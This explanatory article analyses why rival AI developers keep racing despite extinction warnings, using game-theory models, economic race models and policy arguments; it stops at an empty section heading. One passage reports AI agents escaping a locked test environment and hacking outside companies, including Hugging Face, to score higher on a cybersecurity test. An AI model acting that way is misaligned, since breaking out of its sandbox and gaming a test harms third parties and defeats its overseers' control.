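# Why competing AI developers may not stop despite warnings, and the comparison with the Great Filter

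## What is the claim that AI developers cannot stop?

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the best-known American ones, and they compete with each other and with Chinese companies. Many people who work at these companies, including some who run them, say that the technology could end in catastrophe, by which some mean human extinction, yet they continue to build it. A common explanation is that the developers are in a race that none of them can leave, because none gains by slowing down alone, even though each might prefer that all slow down. Some writers suggest that civilisations on other planets could face the same kind of race, and that it could be part of the Great Filter, Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation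 visible across space.

### The warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, but the labs did not pause. In September Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were in a "race to the bottom", though he also said he had not expected the letter to stop them.

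Two months after the letter, the heads of three leading developers signed a one-sentence warning that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety published the sentence in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, but no Meta executive did.

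On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out a week later and was soon signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. The count had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when the software developer Willison (2026) wrote about it.

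The signatories argue that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. They say society may therefore need a way to gain time. But each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole field at once. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They used the word "pace" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

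The AI workers who supported *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted only the option of a pause. Some had reservations even about that. In comments saved on the first day in a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, however, thought the wording was far too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way AI experts disagree about extinction, the authorities would close the bridge at once.

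Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. The signatories were a small share of all staff. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an estimate of 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These percentages are rough because they rely on LinkedIn headcounts. The statement is good evidence of what many senior people think, but weak evidence of the typical employee's views.

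On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing and public anger about data centres, and notes that the larger audience does not make Coxon's claim any more credible than the earlier ones.

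Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when his shares would have vested, so he had no stake in its valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, wrote in reply to the resignation that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models low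 and was worried instead about AI that improves itself.

This probability is a personal judgment about something that has never happened, so nobody can measure it. Many serious researchers put it far lower, some at effectively zero, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Still, the figure is not an outlier. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) cites 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about the risk, and 25% from Amodei for things going "really, really badly", which is broader than extinction. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

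### The work goes on

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, on 3 September 2026. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Two days after that, OpenAI told reporters that it had been training a significantly more powerful model since 28 August. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training or testing that summer while they investigated their models' break-ins. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations Nolan put at more than $1 trillion for OpenAI and close to $2 trillion for Anthropic.

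Before he left, Coxon discussed the industry's course with many colleagues, and most agreed that it carried serious risks. He told TIME, in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he had found an atmosphere of "almost resignation". He said those who stayed had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

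### The argument in steps

Economists and game theorists have long studied this kind of situation, and their usual example is fishing. Suppose ten boats share a bay, and each season every skipper chooses between a modest catch and a heavy one. A heavy catch earns the skipper an extra $30,000, but it thins the stock, which costs each of the ten boats $5,000. A skipper who switches to heavy fishing therefore gains a net $25,000, whatever the other nine do. If all ten switch, each gains $30,000 but loses $50,000, so everyone is $20,000 worse off than if all had kept to modest catches.

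In the vocabulary of game theory, the modest catch and the heavy catch are the *strategies* open to each skipper. The money a skipper ends up with, given what everybody chose, is the *payoff*. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Ten boats fishing heavily is an equilibrium, because a skipper who goes back to the modest catch while the others carry on loses another $25,000. Ten boats fishing modestly is not one. The bay has ended in a *coordination failure*: an outcome worse for everyone than one they could reach by acting together, which no one can escape by acting alone. (This example is a prisoner's dilemma. Other games, such as the stag hunt and chicken, have different payoffs and leave more or less room for restraint.)

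Applied to AI, the claim runs as follows:

1. Several developers, in more than one country, are able to build more powerful AI.
2. Being first pays, in money, in market position and perhaps in military power.
3. The harm falls on everyone. A developer that holds back gives up the gains and remains exposed to whatever its rivals build.
4. No developer can bind the others to hold back, or check that they are doing so.
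5. A warning can therefore persuade every developer that the danger is real and still stop none of them, because it leaves the first four points as they were.

The claim is that, under present arrangements, no AI company would be better off if it stopped alone. "Cannot stop" is a loose description, because any company could switch off its training runs at any time.

The third step is less secure than it looks because it needs a further premise. A skipper who overfishes bears a tenth of the damage, whereas a developer whose system kills everyone dies too, and no market share makes up for that. The comparison with fishing therefore holds only if a rival would soon build much the same system when one developer held back, so that the danger would hardly shrink. That is plausible when several developers are about equally advanced. It is much less plausible when one has a long lead, because its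 own next model may be most of the danger.

The fourth step describes the situation in 2026, which the July signatories want to change. Some of them also implicitly dispute that the fifth step follows from the fourth. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs can all see that the others want to slow down too. On this view, if enough people warn of the danger publicly, each developer learns that its rivals share the fear, which may make a deal easier to reach.

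The idea is older than the AI industry. In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so they all add animals until the pasture fails. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would not help and proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented many villages and fisheries that had looked after a commons for generations under their own rules, and her work is the standard reply to Hardin's pessimism. Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) brought the argument to the people who would later worry about AI. Alexander took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" and used it for a pattern he found in arms races, polluted lakes and much else. When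 competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, those who do so push out those who refuse, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. Alexander hoped a superintelligence with human values and enough power would end the competition, but the race to build one is now the best-known example of the pattern.

### Other reasons to continue

A coordination failure is only one reason why people might keep building something they call dangerous.

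AI developers may not really believe in the danger. Coxon wrote, as quoted in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and he told TIME that more people there than at Anthropic had come just for the money or had not thought about it. Critics cited by Axios in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) make a harsher charge, that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favour the largest firms. That charge fits Coxon badly, given the shares he gave up. It is harder to dismiss for companies about to list on the stock market, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed out that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

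Or they may accept the danger and think the benefits are worth it. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed the July statement but wrote, in a post that Zvi reprinted, of being against stopping and on the side of "eliminating death and disease". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has gone further and argued that putting superintelligence in many people's hands would keep a few firms and states from controlling the future, as Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Someone who holds either of these views, doubt or optimism, would probably keep building even without rivals, whereas a developer caught in a coordination failure would slow down.

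Developers may also continue because they think they are safer than their rivals, the explanation hardest to separate from the race. Coxon gives this as Anthropic's reason, saying that its staff understand the stakes but feel they must get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Such a developer still needs rivals to justify its hurry, but it sees its own work as lowering the risk. Any number of developers can believe they are the safest, though at most one can be right, and each that acts on the belief gives the others another competitor to fear. TIME's *Ilya Sutskever* counts at least three companies founded on this reasoning, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and observes that the race has sped up with each new entrant. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in May 2024 amid disputes over safety. Leike, who resigned the same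 month, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", now works at Anthropic.

Companies, and probably individuals, have a mix of these motives. Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic and posted in a personal capacity in support of Coxon, attributed the continued work to commercial incentives and a belief that competitors are less responsible. The July statement suggests that the race is a large part of the reason for many senior people, since they asked for a way to slow all developers at once. But signing required little of them and committed no company to anything. A developer would give much stronger evidence of this motive by accepting a binding limit on its own training, on condition that its rivals accepted the same one.

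## Why would no developer stop alone?

If a developer believes the warnings, whether it benefits from continuing depends largely on how much danger it adds to what its rivals would create anyway. A two-player game makes this precise.

### A game for two labs

Two equally advanced labs each choose whether to race towards a very powerful AI system or to pause. Five quantities matter:

- V is the value of being first. If both labs race, each can expect half of it.
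- L is what each lab loses in a catastrophe, whichever lab causes it.
- S is what each lab gets if both pause, such as the income from its existing products.
- p1 is the chance of catastrophe if only one lab races.
- p2 is the chance if both race. It is normally higher, because two labs can make mistakes and each has less time for safety work.

If neither lab races, there is no catastrophe. A lab that pauses while its rival races gets none of the prize but still suffers in any disaster. On average, then, each lab can expect:

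| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The lab pauses | S | −p1L |
| The lab races | (1 − p1)V − p1L | (1 − p2)V/2 − p2L |

Suppose the rival is racing. A lab that joins in gains a half share of the prize, provided nothing goes wrong, and raises the chance of catastrophe from p1 to p2. Racing is the better choice when

(1 − p2)V/2 > (p2 − p1)L.

The lab weighs its share of the prize against the risk it would add by racing, p2 − p1, and the total risk hardly matters. Let the prize V be 100 and the loss from catastrophe L be 2,000, and suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% if only the rival continues and 51% if the lab joins in. The extra percentage point of risk raises the lab's expected loss by 20. Its half share of the prize, with a 49% chance of surviving, is worth 24.5. The lab therefore races, even though it now thinks catastrophe is more likely than not.

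If the rival is pausing, the lab could remove the danger by pausing too, so it has to weigh all of p1 against its gain from racing. It races only if (1 − p1)V − p1L is more than S. A warning about the total risk can therefore persuade a lab to keep to a joint pause but give it almost no reason to stop alone.

### Three versions of the game

The figures below are invented, and only their proportions matter. In all three versions V is 100 and S is 50.

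| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in a catastrophe (L) | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Risk if one races (p1) | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Risk if both race (p2) | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Payoff if both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Payoff from racing alone | 70 | −5 | 58 |
| Payoff if both race | 17 | −73 | −73 |
| Payoff from pausing alone | −25 | −100 | −40 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 70 instead of 50 if the rival pauses, and 17 instead of −25 if the rival races. So both labs race and get 17 each, when they would have got 50 each by pausing, and this is true even if they sincerely believe in the 6% risk. A promise to pause is worth little because whoever breaks it gains 20, and even a lab that is certain its rival will pause has this reason to race. Somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty for racing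 of more than 20 would sustain a joint pause, but it would have to exceed 42 to make a lab pause while its rival raced.

If both labs come to see a catastrophe as four times worse, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but each may run off after a hare. Racing against a paused rival now brings −5, so neither lab wants to break a joint pause. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI seems to have had something like this in mind when he called racing at all costs "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). But pausing alone brings −100, worse than the −73 from racing together. Joint pausing and joint racing are therefore both equilibria, and the labs can get stuck racing only because each expects the other to race.

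Promises are much more useful in a stag hunt, since nobody gains by breaking them. With these payoffs, a lab should pause even if it thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that its rival will. Warnings also help, by turning the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With the risks at 5% and 6%, this happens once L passes 900. Above 4,700, a lab would stop even if its rival kept going. Fear alone could therefore end the race, but only if the labs thought a catastrophe was at least 47 times as bad as winning was good.

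Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, arises when one lab racing is much safer than two. That could happen if a lab with no close rival took its time over testing. Each lab would then like to be the only one that continues, but would rather stop than have both continue. In this game one lab does stop alone, and the other takes the prize. A lab can gain by frightening its rival with warnings while carrying on itself, or by publicly committing never to stop. A promise to pause is also weaker than in the stag hunt, because a lab that trusts its rival to pause has a reason to race.

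Real developers disagree about the danger, and this makes restraint harder because one unworried lab can draw a more worried rival into the race. Suppose one lab puts the loss at 500 and the other at 2,000, and the risk is 5% if one lab races (p1) and 6% if both do. The less worried lab races whatever the other does. The more worried lab sees this and races too, because its expected payoff is −73 if it races and −100 if it stops. If p1 is 2% instead, the more worried lab drops out and the less worried lab develops the technology alone.

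The labs in this game are also equally advanced. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states, one of which may be ahead, and assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They found that the pressure to race was strongest when the two were nearly level. A state with a long lead may find it sensible to pause, but its rival may then keep racing in the hope of overtaking it. A joint pause becomes easier to sustain as the advantage of winning shrinks. The 15% figure is based on opinion surveys, but the effect of a lead does not depend on its exact value. Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

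A model of AI competition also needs more than two players. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic believes a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. Including many teams in a model raises further questions about how rivals affect one another.

### The chief executives

Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, believes that the heads of AI companies are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes him as saying that if a chief executive refused to release another system until the company knew how to control it, the company would go out of business, the investors would fire the chief executive, and "no good would come of it". Russell thinks these executives are "really quite terrified". One told him that governments would not step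 in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded that as the best case because the alternative was a larger disaster later. Russell had told Fortune (2026) in February that he believed each of them "wants to disarm" but could not do so alone.

Russell's evidence does not settle which game the developers are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a chief executive would sign a binding agreement to stop but would cheat if that were safe, while in a stag hunt he would keep to it willingly. Demis Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every company and country joined, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. A chief executive in either game would say this. Only his behavior after his rivals had stopped would show which game he was in.

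Russell also overstates Dario Amodei's position when he says that Amodei, like Hassabis, wants to stop. At Davos Amodei agreed only that a slightly slower pace would be better for the world. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for pacing.

The financial pressure is easier to observe. Martin points out in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell in the days after the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, when both companies were preparing to go public. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. Still, investors do not decide everything. Altman also said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing.

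Staff can push a company to stop or to keep going. Many hold shares in their employer, so they gain when it stays ahead, though Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his had vested. Staff can also overrule a company's board. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and he returned within days. The board had complained about his candour and did not mention the pace of AI, but a board that wanted to halt training would have to consider the same threat.

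### "Someone else will build it"

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. In the two-lab game, the argument is that a lab may as well take part because p2 is hardly greater than p1, meaning the danger is almost the same with or without that lab.

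The argument is much older than AI companies. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish version of a 1975 essay, describes a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would do the work. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of teaching notes, gives two replies that Glover discusses. An act that seems to make no difference may start a spiral by influencing what other people do. It can also be unfair not to do one's part, even when the outcome would be the same.

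Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that whoever fills a vacancy usually leaves another one behind, which someone else must then fill. A researcher who turns down a job at an AI company may be replaced by someone who would otherwise have worked for a rival, or on safety. Refusing the job can therefore do more or less good than it seems to.

Events in early 2026 gave the argument some support. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon cut its use of them. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But OpenAI could replace Anthropic quickly because it already had a suitable model. If the most advanced developer stopped training new models, its rivals would first have to catch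 up, so stopping would delay the danger by roughly the length of its lead.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them to work on alignment. A developer two years ahead of its competitors could provide that time by stopping alone, but one that is a month ahead could provide very little. In its revised safety policy, Anthropic promises to delay development when safety requires it, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

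Even where the argument that someone else will build it anyway is correct, it may be correct only because so many people believe it. Martin finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a conviction that somebody will build whatever can be built. In a stag hunt, that conviction is enough to keep everyone racing, because each developer correctly expects the others to continue and so continues too. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore treats the decision not to build as a collective question, one for professional codes as well as private conscience. It also holds that, as a matter of integrity, it makes a moral difference whether we build the harmful system or someone else does.

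### The "race to the top"

A developer may also keep going because it hopes to change how the others behave. Amodei believes that Anthropic can make its competitors safer by competing with them, which he calls a "race to the top". By this he means showing that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success, so that rivals come under pressure to copy them. He insists that this is different from trying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He also fears that if careful companies gave up, authoritarian states would end up with powerful AI.

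Amodei's best example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

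The evidence for this is mostly his own testimony. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that rival labs have similar safety frameworks, but that pressure from regulators could explain the resemblance just as well. The recruitment explanation is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice. It is less plausible for practices that require a company to give up much of its lead, because losing that lead would hurt the company more than losing a few job candidates.

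Critics make the more serious charge that careful entrants such as OpenAI and then Anthropic speed up the race they deplore by taking talent and customers from the others. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes how, when one company builds the most effective version of an ethically dubious model, holding back becomes a competitive disadvantage for everybody else. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, or how careless the other companies would have been, so neither side can prove its case. But Amodei concedes the critics' main point, and the remaining dispute is whether the gain in safety has outweighed the lost time.

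Safety work can also make an agreement to stop harder to keep, because it makes racing less deadly. Suppose better safety practices cut both risks in the stag hunt by 60%, so that p1 falls to 2% and p2 to 2.4%. If both labs race, each now gets 0.8 instead of −73. But racing alone now brings 58, more than the 50 from a joint pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

### The Manhattan Trap

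States, like companies, may race to build AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. Such proposals rest on the assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to protect their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions but argue that they are reasons for states not to race.

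If both are true, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. The United States could hardly hide a project of that size. The rival might hold off if it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety. A decisive advantage also requires AI to improve so fast that nobody can catch up, which is when its makers are most likely to lose control of it. If they did keep control, a handful of people would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive such a victory.

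Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Inspections would therefore not have to be perfect, and Katzke and Futerman expect the enormous data centres to be easy to spot.

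The strength of this argument depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security and so value winning mainly as a way to avoid losing. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake would value winning more, and the prisoner's dilemma could return. It could also return if superintelligence brought an advantage large enough to be worth racing for but not decisive enough to provoke an attack. The argument also fits companies less well than states, because a company that loses the race does not face conquest and its shareholders want the rewards of winning.

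Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, it will build its own. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision. So neither side will stop just because the technology is dangerous. Each also needs reason to believe that the other will hold back.

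Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise warn that a race could bring defeat, war or the loss of human control. They want the United States to improve safety on its own and with others. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that people can race without good reason. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city would have a poor reason to join in if its only reason were that others are doing it.

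### Playing more than once

The two labs above choose only once, but AI companies release new models every few months and can respond to what the others did last time. In the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. A simple program called tit for tat did best. It cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move.

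Labs have more reason to keep an agreement to pause if the prisoner's dilemma is repeated. Suppose each lab pauses for as long as the other does, and races forever after if the other cheats. A lab that cheats gets 70 instead of 50 in that round, but 17 instead of 50 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is therefore the better choice if, after each round, there is at least a 38% chance of another. This calculation treats a catastrophe as a loss in a single round, although a real one might end the game. The labs need no court or treaty, but each must be able to see when the other has cheated. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

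Repetition probably helps with everyday matters such as testing models before release, since a company that cheats this year still has to deal with its rivals next year. It works much less well if one round can decide everything. Suppose the prize in the present round is 1,000 instead of 100, and later rounds are unchanged. A lab that cheats then gains 875 at once, and the agreement holds only if the chance of another round is above 96%. But after a decisive prize there may be no further round, because the winner is too far ahead for anyone to punish. If the labs know which round will be the last, they have no reason to hold back in it. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start.

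Many developers think that recursive self-improvement could produce such a prize, so agreements based on repetition may weaken when they matter most. A stag hunt is more stable because neither lab wants to cheat, even in the last round, but it can also fail if the prize grows. With the stag hunt's figures, racing alone becomes the better choice again once being first is worth about 158 instead of 100.

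## What do race models and experiments predict?

The two labs in the previous section could only race or pause, but real developers also choose how careful to be and how fast to go, and they react to what they learn about each other. Researchers have been building models that include these choices since at least 2013, and a few have run experiments in which volunteers play out races for money. The models can help explain what makes competitors careful or reckless, but they cannot forecast the chance of a catastrophe, because whoever builds one has to assume how dangerous the technology is.

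### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

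A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, the *enmity*, measures how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). So it overtakes whenever

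s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can foresee this, so it sets its safety no higher than Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is more than 1). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same technology and lead, the risk falls to 60% at an enmity of 0.5 and to zero at 0.2. In Katzke and Futerman's example, where the United States regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, the enmity is 1.

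More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum μ, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so a crowded field leaves the leader less room for precautions. What the teams know matters as well. With μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
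|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

A team has no particular reason to take risks if it knows neither its own capability nor its rivals'. But if it knows it is weak, it can see that it will win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close can see that it may lose if it is careful. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were roughly in the position of not knowing their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard the problem was.

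Adding teams raises the risk in the model, with one exception. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners.

### More competitors

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) used a different model and reached a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. As more firms enter, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though AGI now has a negative expected value for them.

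Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A lab in the two-lab game could race for the same reason. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. The paper presents this as a challenge to the logic of nuclear deterrence, in which a large enough shared catastrophe makes both sides hold back. The challenge holds only for certain values of the prize and the risk. In the two-lab game, a lab would still stop if it thought its own entry added enough danger.

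Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to quantify the effect of competition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, puts 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

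| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The row for three labs is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning until three labs would choose to spend half their computing power on capability. The model's contribution is its estimate of how much a common rule would change, but that estimate also depends on the assumption that safety research works. In the model, a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later level of capability. If the labs learned nothing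 from it, a delay would only expose everyone to dangerous systems for longer, and the labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

Gan also separated two reasons for racing. A lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and arriving earlier improves its odds of winning. When Gan removed only the effect of speed on the odds, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 12%. Removing only the first reason lowered it to 33%. Each reason makes the other worse, so these reductions cannot be added together.

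The models differ on how much one careful firm can influence its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down in response to a firm that convincingly commits to safety. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab has almost no effect on the other two. A large slowdown makes them slow down too, but not as much, and the industry ends up much less safe than it would be under a common rule. A developer that hopes to lead by example would need to know which model is closer to the truth, but neither includes data on how real labs respond.

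Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can even slow AI deployment, because a firm may wait to learn from a rival's experience. This is plausible for faults that injure customers or embarrass the company, but no one could learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

### Does it help to know how far rivals have got?

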